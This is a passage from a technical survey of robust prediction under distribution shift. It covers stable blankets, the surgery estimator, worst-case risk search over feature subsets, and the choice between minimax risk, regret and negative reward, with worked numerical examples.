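The stable blanket would predict Y perfectly at X1 = 1, because X2 equals Y there. But predicting Y perfectly raises the average squared prediction at X1 = 1, so the follower picks X1 = 0, where X2 is useless for predicting Y.

If the leader does not know the follower's objective, the worst-case risk over 𝓔 is an upper bound on the loss, and Theorem 5 gives conditions under which the stable blanket has the lowest such bound. Choosing by this bound may be too cautious if the follower isn't an adversary. Kühne and colleagues give an example with a predictor based on the difference between two features that share an offset. Its risk rises from ⅔ to 4/3 in an environment where one of the features becomes independent noise, while the stable blanket's risk stays at 1. A follower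 who wants low predictions avoids that environment, because it raises the average prediction from 0 to ⅓. The leader would then do better with the difference, although the stable blanket is safer in the worst case.

### Simulated games

Kühne and colleagues tested these results on their five-feature system and a nonlinear version of it. The leader's predictor used the parents, the stable blanket or all five features. The follower could shift X1 and X4 by at most b. Two small neural networks computed the shifts, and the one for X4 could use the value of Y. For each predictor, Kühne and colleagues trained these networks either to raise the leader's squared error or to lower the average prediction. Theorem 3 covers both objectives.

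In the linear version, the leader used the exact regression coefficients, and the risks of the predictors using the parents and the stable blanket stayed constant as b increased. The predictor with all five features had an advantage only when b was small. This does not contradict Theorem 5, because the theorem requires strong interventions and the shifts here are bounded. The system does satisfy A2's graph condition, since X5 is not a child of Y.

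In the nonlinear version, the leader had to learn the predictors from data, and the follower could exploit errors in the fitted regressions. Kühne and colleagues compared training sets of 1,000, 4,000 and 50,000 observations. With more data, the errors of the parent and stable-blanket predictors depended less on b. More data did not stabilise the predictor that used all features, because the follower changes the relation between those features and Y.

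The results were similar when the shift in X4 could also depend on X1 and X3. Replacing the single follower with individuals who each chose their own shifts also made almost no difference. The leader knew the true graph in all these games, so the results show how well each subset predicts but not whether an analyst could find that subset from data.

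## How can the subset with the lowest worst-case risk be found?

In the machine-part example, a search over invariant subsets would not include the predictor with the lower worst-case risk. In *Which Invariance Should We Transfer?*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2023) search a wider family of predictors that includes this one, and choose among them by estimated worst-case risk.

### Treating the mutable variables as if someone had set them

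A mutable variable is a feature whose own equation changes between environments. All other features are stable. A stable feature's distribution can still differ between environments, because its causes may change.

Let M be the set of mutable variables and S the set of stable ones. Each subset S′ of S gives one interventional predictor:

f_S′(x) = E[Y | x_S′, do(x_M)].

The expression do(x_M) means that the expected value is taken in an altered model, where an outside intervention sets the mutable variables to their observed values. These variables still affect others in the model, but their values are no longer evidence about their causes.

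If the analyst observes every relevant variable, the distribution behind the predictor that uses all of S is

p(y | x_S, do(x_M)) ∝ p(y | parents of Y) × the product of p(x_i | parents of X_i) over the stable features.

Ordinary conditioning on all the features would add a factor for each mutable variable. Only these factors differ between environments, so leaving them out gives the same function in every environment.

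In the three-feature system, X2 is the only mutable variable and affects nothing else, so the predictor that uses all of S is ½·X1 + ½·X3. Adding the instrument X4 := Y + X2 + noise changes this predictor to the average of X1, X3 and X4 − X2, which predicts better than the stable blanket in every environment.

### The surgery estimator

*Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria, 2018) introduced this way of predicting with the example of a diagnostic tool for lung cancer. Lung cancer causes chest pain, and aspirin relieves it. Smokers are more likely both to have lung cancer and to be prescribed aspirin, but the data do not record smoking. Prescribing habits differ between hospitals, so aspirin is the mutable variable.

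Aspirin use suggests that a patient smokes, but how strongly depends on the hospital. Conditioning on aspirin is therefore unsafe, and so is conditioning on chest pain, which aspirin affects. The only invariant subset is the empty set, which gives every patient the same risk. The interventional predictor can use both features:

P(cancer | pain, do(aspirin)) ∝ P(cancer) · P(pain | cancer, aspirin).

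Suppose one patient in ten has cancer. Without aspirin, 80 per cent of patients with cancer and 20 per cent of the others have chest pain, and aspirin halves both figures. A patient without pain then has a 2.7 per cent risk of cancer if they do not take aspirin and 6.9 per cent if they do. The risk is higher with aspirin because the drug could be masking the pain. The predictor uses aspirin's effect on pain, which is the same in every hospital, and ignores the association between aspirin and smoking.

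The name "surgery" refers to the graph, where do(.) cuts every arrow into the mutable variables. The estimator needs a causal graph with the mutable variables marked, and it works as follows:

1. For each subset of the stable features, check whether the training data determine the interventional predictor. With hidden variables they sometimes do not. An existing procedure, the ID algorithm, settles the question and supplies a formula if there is one.
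2. Estimate each available formula from the training data.
3. Compute the loss of each resulting predictor on held-out training data.
4. Return the predictor with the lowest loss.

Subbaswamy and colleagues prove that this works whenever an invariant subset exists, and also in some cases where none does. The room with an unrecorded number of people can become one of these cases if the analyst also measures the radiator's heat output. The heater setting must affect the temperature only through this output, and the number of people must not affect the output directly. The surgery estimator then predicts the temperature for the observed output at every heater setting in the training data, and averages these predictions, weighting each by how common its setting was. The resulting function is the same in all environments, and Subbaswamy and colleagues prove that no other predictor has a lower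 worst-case risk.

The estimator can handle even changes in the equation for Y, which leave no subset invariant. In the cancer example, it then drops the factor P(cancer) and uses only P(pain | cancer, aspirin).

In a linear simulation of the cancer example, they compared the surgery estimator with pooled regression and with Algorithm 1 of Rojas-Carulla and colleagues. The surgery estimator had 1,000 observations from one environment, while the other two had 10,000 from ten. Pooled regression had the lowest error close to the training environments, but only the surgery estimator's error stayed low as the prescribing policy moved away from the training policies. Algorithm 1 should have returned the empty set but selected all the features in 70 per cent of 500 runs.

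Interventional predictors discard some stable information. Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria (2019), in *A Universal Hierarchy of Shift-Stable Distributions*, point out that do(.) cuts all the arrows into a variable even if only one is unstable. Suppose a thermometer's response to the room temperature varies between buildings, but draughts affect the thermometer and the room in the same way everywhere. Setting the thermometer's reading from outside removes the effects of both temperature and draughts on it. A counterfactual predictor uses the reading as it would have been without the unstable effect of temperature, so it can keep the effect of draughts. The known method for doing this assumes linear equations.

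### What validation loss leaves out

An interventional predictor is the same function in every environment, but its risk can vary. Validation loss measures that risk only under the training conditions. The 2018 paper calls the surgery estimator optimal among stable predictors, but the proof relies on the search returning the predictor with the lowest validation loss, so the result does not cover the worst case. The paper proves worst-case optimality only when the predictor that uses all of S either is an ordinary conditional expectation or does not depend on the values of the mutable variables.

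Liu and colleagues ask which subset S′ has the lowest worst-case risk in general. In their set of environments, each mutable variable can respond to its parents in any way, while the equations for Y and the stable features stay fixed.

By their Theorem 4.1, no subset of S has a lower worst-case risk than S if the graph condition in Kühne and colleagues' A2 holds, which means that no stable child of Y descends from a mutable child.

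In the formula for p(y | x_S, do(x_M)), a stable feature's factor cancels unless the feature is a child of Y. Under this condition, the remaining factors involve only Y's parents, its stable children and those children's parents. These variables form the stable blanket, so the interventional predictor that uses all of S is the stable-blanket predictor, which is worst-case optimal when the mutable variables can change this freely.

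The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Adding X4 to the three-feature system violates it, because Y and its mutable child X2 both affect X4. Using all the stable features is still best in that larger system.

### When it is safer to ignore a stable feature

Claim 4.6 of Liu and colleagues states that adding stable information can hurt, even with only three binary variables: a target Y, a mutable variable X_M that depends on Y, and a stable feature X1 that depends on both. Their example mistakenly gives two different values for one probability, but the claim is correct, as the following numbers show.

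Y again indicates whether a machine part is faulty, and the probability of a fault is now 0.2. X_M is 1 if staff switch the testing machine on and 0 if they leave it off, and X1 is the displayed result. When the machine is on, it flags every faulty part and 25 per cent of the sound ones. When it is off, the display shows a random result.

The predictor that ignores X1 gives every part a 0.2 probability of being faulty. Its Brier risk is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, whatever the staff do. The predictor that uses X1 gives these probabilities:

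- Machine on, part flagged: 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25) = 0.5.
- Machine on, part not flagged: 0.
- Machine off: 0.2, whatever the display shows.

For a faulty part, its expected squared error is 0.25 with the machine on and 0.64 with it off. For a sound part, the error is 0.25 × 0.5² = 0.0625 with the machine on and 0.04 with it off. If staff know the state of each part, they can follow any of four fixed rules:

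| When staff switch the machine on | Risk using X1 | Risk ignoring X1 |
|---|---|---|
| never | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| always | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| only for faulty parts | 0.082 | 0.16 |
| only for sound parts | 0.178 | 0.16 |

Under the last rule, the predictor gains nothing from the test's ability to detect faults, but the test's false alarms still increase its risk. The predictor's worst-case risk is 0.178, so ignoring the test is safer.

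Selecting by validation loss would lead to the opposite choice. If staff in the training environments test a random fraction q of the parts, the predictor that uses X1 has a risk of 0.16 − 0.06·q. This is lower than the other predictor's risk in every such environment, so the surgery estimator would select the predictor that uses X1.

The careful-and-quick-test example has the same graph, but in that example using the test result lowers the worst-case risk. So when the condition of Theorem 4.1 fails, the analyst cannot tell from the graph alone whether to use a feature, and has to estimate the worst-case risk.

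### Training a network to find the worst environment

A worst-case risk covers infinitely many environments, because each mutable variable can depend on its parents in infinitely many ways, including random ones. Liu and colleagues prove in Theorem 4.8 that only deterministic rules need to be considered. For every subset S′, the worst-case risk over all environments equals the highest risk over all functions h that set each mutable variable from the values of its parents, which may include Y.

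A deterministic rule always attains the worst-case risk because risk is an average. If a mutable variable takes several values at random for given values of its parents, the expected loss is a weighted average of the losses at those values, so putting all the weight on the worst value never lowers it. With several mutable variables, the same argument applies to each in turn, in causal order. The machine-part example has only four deterministic rules, so the table gives the exact worst cases.

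With continuous variables it is impossible to list all the rules, so they represent h by a small neural network. For each subset S′, the procedure is:

1. Shuffle the observed values of the mutable variables across the data points, which breaks their link with their causes. Then use estimated structural equations to regenerate the variables that depend on them.
2. Fit f_S′ by regressing Y on the features in S′ and the mutable variables in these artificial data.
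3. Let the network h set the mutable variables from their parents, and regenerate the variables that depend on them.
4. Adjust the network to make the squared error of f_S′ as large as possible, and record the maximum.

The analyst then picks the subset with the lowest maximum risk. If the condition of Theorem 4.1 holds, the search is unnecessary and the algorithm returns the whole stable set.

This procedure compares only interventional predictors, and Kühne and colleagues note that the one it selects need not be worst-case optimal among all predictors. Even when it is, another predictor may be preferable. In the machine-part example, no predictor can have a worst-case risk below 0.16, because the staff may never switch the machine on. A predictor that gives flagged parts a probability of 0.4 instead of 0.5, and otherwise agrees with the one that uses X1, also has a worst-case risk of 0.16.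 It never does worse than ignoring the test, and its risk falls to 0.104 if staff test every part. The procedure would not find this one because it is not an interventional predictor.

### Grouping subsets that give the same predictor

Training a network for every subset soon becomes impractical. But many subsets share a predictor, so Liu and colleagues group them into equivalence classes and test one subset from each class.

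Two subsets are equivalent if, once the mutable variables have been set from outside, knowing some of the features they share makes all their other features uninformative about Y. For example, suppose the stable features are A and B, in the chain Y → A → B. B adds no information about Y once A is known, so {A} and {A, B} are equivalent. The four subsets therefore fall into three classes: the empty set, {B}, and {A} together with {A, B}.

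A recursive algorithm finds the classes from the graph of Y and the stable features:

1. Find the neighbours of Y, meaning the features that share an arrow with it. Subsets that contain different neighbours are never equivalent, because no other feature can make a neighbour uninformative.
2. For each possible choice of neighbours, build a smaller graph of the remaining features. It treats the chosen neighbours as known and the others as hidden, and adds edges for any dependence this creates.
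3. Repeat the process in each smaller graph until Y has no neighbours left. All subsets of the features that remain are then equivalent.

In the chain, Y's only neighbour is A. If A is in the subset, B becomes irrelevant and the branch ends with one class. If A is not in the subset, B becomes a neighbour of Y, so including B gives a second class and excluding it gives a third.

The algorithm's running time is proportional to the number of classes. It also doesn't need the direction of every arrow, because all graphs that imply the same independences give the same classes.

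How much this saves depends on the shape of the graph. Their results for chains and rings give these counts for 24 stable features:

| Arrangement of the 24 features | Number of classes |
|---|---|
| one chain starting at Y | 25 |
| two chains of 12, both starting at Y | 169 |
| one ring that passes through Y | 301 |
| twelve chains of 2, all starting at Y | 531,441 |
| every feature next to Y, with no other links | 16,777,216 |

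The last row equals the total number of subsets, so grouping doesn't reduce the count there. In a single chain, only the included feature closest to Y matters, so there are 25 classes, one for each of the 24 features and one for the empty set. With separate chains, the class counts multiply, so two chains of 12 give 13 × 13 = 169 classes.

Each feature with more than two neighbours can double the number of classes. The number of classes is polynomial in the total number of features if the number of these features grows no faster than the logarithm of that total and the remaining features form only a few chains. Otherwise, the number of classes grows faster than any polynomial.

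They also applied the search to Alzheimer's disease data with 25 features, 22 of which were brain regions. The learned graph violated the condition of Theorem 4.1, so the algorithm had to search. The search found 25,307 classes and took 42 hours, or about six seconds per class. They estimate that testing all 2^25 subsets (about 33.6 million) would have taken 6.4 years. That estimate seems too high, because three of the features were mutable and the search only needs subsets of the other 22. At the same speed, testing those 4.2 million subsets would take about nine and a half months, about 166 times as long as the grouped search.

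### Results on simulated data

Liu and colleagues tested the method on a simulated system with eight stable features and two mutable variables. They generated 20 environments with 100 observations each, trained on ten and tested on the other ten, and repeated this five times. In the first setting, the graph satisfied the condition of Theorem 4.1. In the second, an extra arrow from a mutable child of Y to a stable child violated it.

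The table shows the highest mean squared error over the test environments, averaged over the repetitions. It includes IB-IRM, which learns an invariant combination of features instead of choosing a subset.

| Method | Condition holds | Condition fails |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on all features | 1.336 | 1.861 |
| Invariant causal prediction | 1.855 | 2.331 |
| Algorithm 1 of Rojas-Carulla and colleagues | 1.211 | 1.254 |
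| Anchor regression | 0.938 | 1.377 |
| IB-IRM | 1.076 | 1.079 |
| Surgery estimator | 0.926 | 1.101 |
| Lowest estimated worst-case risk | 0.926 | 1.079 |

In the first setting, the whole stable set had the lowest maximum error of all 256 subsets, as the theorem predicts. In the second, estimated worst-case risk ranked the subsets in roughly the same order as maximum test error, while validation loss ranked them in nearly the reverse order.

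The reversed ranking had little effect on the maximum error in this system, however. The surgery estimator's maximum error was only 2 per cent higher than the new method's, and IB-IRM matched the new method. The gap was wider in some of the four other graphs tested, where choosing by worst-case risk instead of validation loss cut the maximum error by 4 to 31 per cent. In one of these graphs, anchor regression did slightly better than both.

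The surgery results come from the paper's own implementation, because no official code was available. The test environments came from the same random process as the training ones, so the maximum risk over ten of them is milder than the theoretical worst case, in which an adversary can choose any rule for the mutable variables.

They also checked the equivalence classes on the simulated data. The maximum errors of subsets in the same class had an average standard deviation of 0.008, while the standard deviation between classes was 1.

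### What the search relies on

The method learns the relevant parts of the graph from the training environments, so the graph need not be known in advance. It classes a feature as mutable if the feature depends on the environment label no matter which other variables the analyst conditions on. It then looks for the mutable children of Y. In the three-feature system, for example, Y is independent of the environment on its own but depends on it once X2 is known. X2 must therefore be a common effect of Y and the environment, so the arrow runs from Y to X2. Errors in these tests carry over to the list of mutable variables, the check of Theorem 4.1, the equivalence classes and the regenerated data.

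Every variable that can change after deployment must also have changed between the training environments. Otherwise the search classes it as stable, and the network h never disturbs it. Nothing in the two original training environments shows that the thermometer X3 could fail, so the estimated worst case omits that possibility. The equation for Y and the graph itself must also stay the same.

Finally, Liu and colleagues assume that no hidden variable affects two or more of the observed ones. The lung cancer example breaks this assumption, because smoking affects both cancer and aspirin use. The surgery estimator can handle that case but does not estimate the worst-case risk. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) instead starts from a graph in which the analyst has marked the mechanisms that can change, and uses data from the training environments to bound how badly a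 given classifier could perform in a new one.

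## Should the worst case be measured by risk or by regret?

Liu and colleagues pick the subset with the lowest estimated worst-case risk. But risk can be high either because the predictor is poor or because the target is hard to predict in that environment with any predictor. If room temperatures fluctuate more in one building than in another, even a good predictor has a higher risk in the first. Regret accounts for this by comparing each predictor's risk with that of the best predictor available in the same environment.

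### Risk, regret and negative reward

Let R_e(f) be the risk of a predictor f in environment e. There are three common ways to score f in that environment, which differ in the benchmark they subtract from this risk:

- **Risk:** R_e(f), with nothing subtracted.
- **Regret:** R_e(f) minus the lowest risk that any predictor in a chosen comparison class has in e.
- **Negative reward:** R_e(f) minus E_e[Y²], the risk of always predicting zero.

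For each predictor, the analyst finds the largest score over the environments, then picks the predictor whose largest score is lowest. This rule is called minimax risk when the score is risk and minimax regret when the score is regret.

Minimax risk comes from the statistician Abraham Wald, who defined risk functions and minimax decision rules in a 1939 paper (MacTutor, *Abraham Wald*). Wald thought minimax reasonable for someone who can't assign probabilities to the possible states of the world (Manski, *Econometrics for Decision Making*, 2019).

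Minimax regret goes back to *The Theory of Statistical Decision* (Savage, 1951), which calls Wald's rule "ultrapessimistic" and objects that it can lead people to ignore any amount of evidence. For example, suppose a standard drug cures half of all patients, and a doctor has trial data on a new drug. If the new drug is slightly worse, any policy of switching after a good enough trial will sometimes switch because of a misleading result, so it will cure fewer than half of patients on average. Under Wald's rule, the doctor therefore keeps the standard drug whatever the trial shows. Minimax regret also counts the patients whom the doctor fails to cure by rejecting a better drug. Manski reports that in common settings of this kind, minimax regret comes close to choosing the treatment that did best in the trial.

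Negative reward comes from Meinshausen and Bühlmann's *Maximin Effects in Inhomogeneous Large-Scale Data* (2014). They maximise the smallest explained variance over all groups of data, which is the same as minimising the largest negative reward if Y has mean zero. They chose zero as the benchmark because a predictor should do no worse than a constant.

### A noisy environment and a quiet one

Suppose an analyst has to choose between two feature subsets. The regression on subset A has a risk of 10 in a noisy environment and 5 in a quiet one. The regression on subset B has risks of 11 and 1. Minimax risk picks A, because its largest risk is 10 and B's is 11. The quiet environment doesn't affect this choice, even though A's risk there is five times B's.

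If the comparison class for regret consists of the two candidates, the benchmark is 10 in the noisy environment and 1 in the quiet one. A then has regrets of 0 and 4, and B has regrets of 1 and 0. Minimax regret therefore selects B, whose risk is 1 higher than A's in the noisy environment but 4 lower in the quiet one.

With negative reward, the choice depends on how well a prediction of zero does. If predicting zero has risks of 20 and 6, the largest negative reward is −1 for A and −5 for B, so the analyst picks B. If predicting zero has risks of 12 and 10, the largest negative reward is −2 for A and −1 for B, so the analyst picks A.

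*Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) uses a similar example to argue for regret in machine learning. A learner must estimate the mean of a number and can answer only 0.3 or 0.6. Under one distribution the number is always 0.1. Under the other it is 0 or 1 with equal probability.

| Answer | Risk, always 0.1 | Risk, 0 or 1 | Largest risk | Largest regret |
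|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

The minimax-risk answer is 0.6, and the minimax-regret answer is 0.3, halfway between the true means of 0.1 and 0.5. Compared with 0.3, answering 0.6 lowers the risk by 0.03 under the noisy distribution and raises it by 0.21 under the other. Noise that no answer can remove accounts for 0.25 of the risk under the noisy distribution.

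Agarwal and Zhang also prove that the worst-case regret of a predictor learned from n observations approaches the lowest possible value as n grows. The gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, or to 1/n for squared error and a convex class of predictors.

### An option that nobody picks

Suppose the analyst adds a third subset, C, with a risk of 6 in the noisy environment and 12 in the quiet one. The benchmark in the noisy environment falls from 10 to 6, which raises the regret of both A and B there by 4.

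| Subset | Noisy | Quiet | Largest risk | Largest regret without C | Largest regret with C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 5 | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 11 | 1 | 11 | 1 | 5 |
| C | 6 | 12 | 12 | – | 11 |

Minimax regret now picks A instead of B, so adding C changes the choice between the other two even though C has by far the largest regret of the three. Minimax risk picks A with or without C. Negative reward is also unaffected, because it scores each candidate independently of the others.

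The statistician Herman Chernoff made this objection in 1954. In a passage that Manski quotes, Chernoff says that an undesirable option should not influence the choice among the rest. This principle is called the independence of irrelevant alternatives, and some decision theorists still reject minimax regret for violating it.

Agarwal and Zhang give an example in which the violation leads to a questionable choice. Three predictors have risks, slightly rounded, of (0, 1), (0.5, 0.9) and (0.51, 0.4) under two distributions. Minimax regret picks the second predictor, whose largest regret is 0.5, compared with 0.51 for the third. But the third is only 0.01 worse than the second under the first distribution and 0.5 better under the second. Minimax risk picks the third, which they consider arguably right. Minimax regret would also pick the third if the first predictor were removed, because that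 predictor sets a benchmark of 0 under the first distribution that neither of the others comes near.

Manski replies that breaking the principle matters only if it makes the decision maker worse off. If minimax regret gives a single choice, no other option is at least as good in every state and better in some. In the example, A is better than B in the noisy environment and worse in the quiet one, so neither choice is a clear mistake. Manski also cites the economist Amartya Sen, who argued that such principles can't settle the matter unless we also consider the context of the decision.

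C can be relevant because it shows that a risk of 6 is possible in the noisy environment. Without C, the lowest known risk there is 10, so B's risk of 11 looks almost unavoidable. However, C achieves its low risk with features that do badly in the quiet environment, so it doesn't show that one predictor could do well in both. If C relies on an unstable feature, an invariance test may remove C from the list, and the analyst then has to decide whether C should still count towards the benchmark.

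Fixing the comparison class in advance avoids this dependence on the list. For example, the analyst could compare every subset with the best regression on all the features in each environment. Adding or removing a candidate then leaves the other candidates' regrets unchanged.

Other decision criteria also have flaws. In *A Rational Decision Criterion, the Iterated Minimax Regret Criterion*, Nordbrock (1974) lists eight desirable properties and notes that none of the commonly used criteria has all of them. An iterated version of minimax regret has all eight, but only for decision problems that meet certain conditions.

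### When the criteria agree

For invariant subsets, the choice of criterion often makes no difference. This follows from the definitions and from the results on stable blankets.

Suppose first that each candidate's risk is the same in every environment. If a candidate has risk r and the benchmark in environment e is b_e, its regret in e is r − b_e, and its largest regret is r minus the smallest benchmark. The smallest benchmark is the same for all candidates, so the candidate with the lowest r also has the lowest worst-case regret. The same argument applies to negative reward, with E_e[Y²] as the benchmark. Worst-case risk, regret and negative reward therefore all pick the candidate with the lowest r.

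Invariant subsets in linear Gaussian models meet this condition. Given the features in such a subset, Y has a normal distribution whose variance doesn't depend on their values. This variance is the risk of the regression on the subset, and invariance makes it the same in every environment. In the three-feature system, {X1} has a risk of 1 and {X1, X3} has a risk of 0.5 at every shift. Their regrets relative to the best invariant subset are 0.5 and 0, and their negative rewards are −1 and −1.5, so {X1, X3} ranks first by all three measures.

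The argument requires the full definition of invariance. If only the conditional mean of Y is the same across environments, the noise around it can still vary, and so can the risk. In nonlinear models, the risk can vary even under the full definition, as it did for the stable blanket in Kühne and colleagues' simulated games.

If one candidate has the lowest risk in every environment, all three criteria pick it, even when risk varies between environments. Subtracting the same benchmark from all candidates doesn't change which one is lowest. By Kühne and colleagues' Lemma 2, the stable blanket is such a candidate among predictors that leave out the forbidden descendants, and under faithfulness every invariant subset leaves them out. So if there are no hidden variables or loops, the stable blanket is the best invariant subset by risk, regret and negative reward, even in a nonlinear model.

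The two criteria can disagree only if risks vary between environments and no candidate is best in all of them. This can happen when some candidates use unstable features, when hidden variables create several stable frontiers, or when the analyst compares interventional predictors.

### How the comparison class affects the choice

The three-feature system is an example once the list includes the regression on all three features. Suppose the analyst fits this regression on the training shifts of +1 and −1 and expects future shifts between −2 and 2. The regression's risk is then lowest at I = 0 and highest at I = ±2.

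| Predictor | Risk at I = 0 | Risk at I = 2 | Largest regret against the better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| {X1, X3} | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.14 |
| All three features | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.02 |

Minimax risk selects {X1, X3}, because its worst-case risk is 0.5, compared with 0.52 for all three features. Minimax regret selects all three, because they lose at most 0.02 relative to {X1, X3} and can gain 0.14. The two criteria select different subsets whenever the bound on the shift is between about 1.87 and 2.65. Above 2.65, minimax regret also leaves X2 out.

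The result changes if the comparison class contains every linear predictor, including those made for a single building. The best predictor for a building, which subtracts its known offset, has a risk of ⅓ at any shift. Each candidate's regret is then its risk minus ⅓, so minimax regret also picks {X1, X3}. More generally, risk and regret rank predictors the same way if the benchmark risk is the same in every environment.

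The example of the testing machine that staff can switch off works similarly. Minimax risk favours the predictor without the test result, because using the result raises the worst-case risk from 0.16 to 0.178. But if staff test only sound parts, the risk of using the result exceeds that of the better predictor by 0.018, which is the most it can. If they test only faulty parts, the risk of ignoring the result exceeds that of the better predictor by as much as 0.078. Minimax regret therefore favours the predictor that uses the test result.

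Widening the comparison class reverses the choice again. If staff test only faulty parts, or only sound ones, a predictor built for that rule can identify the faulty parts from whether the machine is on, so the benchmark is 0 in both cases. The largest regrets then equal the largest risks, 0.178 and 0.16, and minimax regret selects the predictor that ignores the test.

Regret measures what the analyst loses by not picking another candidate if the comparison class is narrow, and also includes losses the analyst could avoid only by knowing the environment in advance if the class is wide. When the analyst is choosing from a fixed list of subsets, the narrow class is closer to the decision being made, but it brings back the problem of irrelevant alternatives.

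### When one environment is much noisier

The main argument for regret concerns noise that differs between environments. Freni, Fries and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Risk Minimization with Random Forests*, split the risk into two parts:

R_e(f) = σ_e² + E_e[(f_e(X) − f(X))²].

Here f_e is the true regression function in environment e, and σ_e² is the variance of the noise around it. The predictor f affects only the second part, which equals the regret if the comparison class contains f_e. Minimax risk can therefore concentrate on an environment just because its σ_e² is large.

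For example, suppose there is one feature with mean 0 and variance 1. In a noisy environment, Y is 3 times the feature plus noise of variance 10. In a quiet one, Y equals the feature plus noise of variance 1. The analyst has to choose one slope for both.

| Criterion | Slope | Risk, noisy | Risk, quiet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax risk | 3 | 10 | 5 |
| Minimax regret | 2 | 11 | 2 |
| Lowest worst-case negative reward | 1 | 14 | 1 |

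Minimax risk chooses the best fit for the noisy environment and ignores the fit in the quiet one. *Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Sub-populations* (Mo, Tang and colleagues, 2024) shows that, in linear regression, minimax risk returns exactly the regression of the noisiest environment if that environment's noise variance is at least as large as the risk its regression has in every other environment. The example meets this condition, since the noise variance is 10 and the regression's risk in the quiet environment is 5. Adding noise to the noisy environment would not change the slope that minimax regret picks.

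With unlimited data, the slope from pooled regression depends on the share of the data that comes from each environment, but not on the noise levels. The slope is 2 with equal shares and 2.8 if nine tenths of the data come from the noisy environment. The three worst-case criteria don't depend on these shares.

The standard model of invariant prediction rules out most of this problem because it assumes that no intervention changes the equation for Y, including its noise. The problem returns if, for example, one hospital records the outcome less accurately than another. A subset can then give the same conditional mean in every hospital but have a much higher risk in one.

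Negative reward also removes the noise, but it favours small coefficients. Meinshausen and Bühlmann show that if the features have the same distribution in every environment, it picks the point closest to zero among all weighted averages of the environments' coefficient vectors. Mo and colleagues show that minimax regret instead picks the centre of the smallest ellipsoid that contains all the coefficient vectors. With one feature, this is the midpoint between the smallest and largest coefficients.

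Shrinking coefficients towards zero can remove an unstable feature. In one of Meinshausen and Bühlmann's examples, the coefficient of the first feature is always 1, and that of the second varies between −4 and 6. Minimising the worst-case negative reward gives coefficients of 1 and 0, which drops the second feature. Pooled regression and minimax regret both give coefficients of 1 and 1. If the second coefficient varied between 2 and 6, minimising the worst-case negative reward would keep the second feature, with a coefficient of 2.

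Each criterion is sensitive to a different kind of outlier. Meinshausen and Bühlmann object that a small extra group of data can change the minimax-regret solution drastically. Adding a third environment with a slope of 9 to the two in the table moves the minimax-regret solution from 2 to 5 but leaves the negative-reward solution at 1. Mo and colleagues object that the negative-reward solution is zero if the features have no linear relation to Y in even one environment, however useful they are elsewhere. If the third environment has a slope of 0 instead, the negative-reward solution is 0 and the minimax-regret solution is 1.5. Meinshausen and Bühlmann regard a solution of zero as a useful warning that an ordinary regression could mislead.

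They also tried their method on over half a million one-minute price movements, using 60 features to predict the euro–dollar exchange rate. Pooled regression did well early in the training period but much worse on later test data. The method based on negative reward performed more evenly in training, and its test performance was similar. This comparison does not include minimax regret.

Regret is also used to train AI agents. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, study agents that learn a wrong goal because it usually leads to the same behaviour as the right one. For example, a simulated mouse may learn to go to the top-left corner of a maze because the cheese is almost always there. They prove that nearly maximising the average reward permits this if mazes with the cheese elsewhere are rare enough in training, whereas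 nearly minimising the worst-case regret does not. Maximising the worst-case reward can fail when some mazes offer little reward to any agent, much as minimax risk can fail with a noisy environment. In their experiments, existing regret-based training methods were more robust than ordinary training but still sometimes produced agents with the wrong goal.

### Worst-case guarantees in new environments

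Freni and colleagues prove two results on how far a worst-case guarantee extends beyond the training environments. Theorem 3 covers mixtures of the training environments, such as a test population with 30 per cent of its data from one and 70 per cent from another. For risk, regret and negative reward, the worst case over all mixtures equals the worst case over the training environments.

For risk and negative reward, the value in a mixture is a weighted average of the values in its environments, so it can't exceed the largest of them. For regret, the benchmark in a mixture is the risk of a single predictor used in all its environments, so it is at least as high as the weighted average of their separate benchmarks. The regret in a mixture is therefore no higher than the weighted average of the separate regrets, so it can't exceed the largest of them either.

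Over the training shifts of +1 and −1, no linear predictor has a lower worst-case risk than the regression on all three features. By Theorem 3, the same holds over all mixtures of the two environments. But these mixtures don't include stronger interventions, and at I = 10 the regression on {X1, X3} does far better. Minimising the worst case over the training environments therefore can't replace an invariance test when larger shifts are possible.

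If the features have the same distribution in every environment, Proposition 6 also covers new environments whose regression function is a weighted average of the training ones. For example, if the training slopes are 1 and 3, it covers a new environment with a slope of 2.5. The guarantee holds for regret and negative reward whatever the noise levels, but for regret the comparison class must contain all these averages. For squared error, it can fail if the new environment is noisier than all the training ones. This failure comes from noise that no predictor could remove, so it doesn't by itself show that the analyst chose badly.

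If the noise variance is the same in every environment, Proposition 6 also holds for squared error. The squared error in each environment is then the regret plus the same constant, so minimax risk and minimax regret have the same solution.

### Random forests that minimise the worst case

Freni and colleagues use random forests to build a predictor for each of the three criteria. A random forest averages many decision trees, each of which divides the feature space into regions and predicts a constant in each. Their preferred method grows the trees as usual and then recomputes the constants to minimise the largest risk, regret or negative reward over the training environments. It uses all the features and does not test for invariance.

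In a simulation with one feature and three environments, the new method reduced the largest squared error from the ordinary forest's 24.88 to 16.75. No predictor can have a true worst-case risk below 16.58 in this simulation, though its error on a finite test sample can be slightly lower. The pooled error rose slightly, from 12.82 to 13.65. Choosing the regions as well as the constants by worst-case risk lowered the largest error only to 16.54 and took almost 40 times as long.

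They then compared the method with magging and group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) in simulations with five features and two to eight environments. Magging fits a separate forest in each environment and takes a weighted average of them. Group DRO trains a neural network to minimise the worst case.

- When only the relation between the features and Y varied, the new method and magging had similarly low worst-case errors, well below those of the ordinary forest and group DRO.
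- When the distribution of the features varied too, the new method did best, and magging no longer consistently beat the ordinary forest.
- When all environments were identical, the new method matched the ordinary forest, so guarding against the worst case cost nothing.

The first two patterns were similar when Freni and colleagues repeated the comparison with regret and negative reward. But they always scored each worst-case method by the criterion used to train it. The noise variance was also the same in all environments, so minimax risk and minimax regret had essentially the same target. These simulations therefore test the algorithm but can't show which criterion is better.

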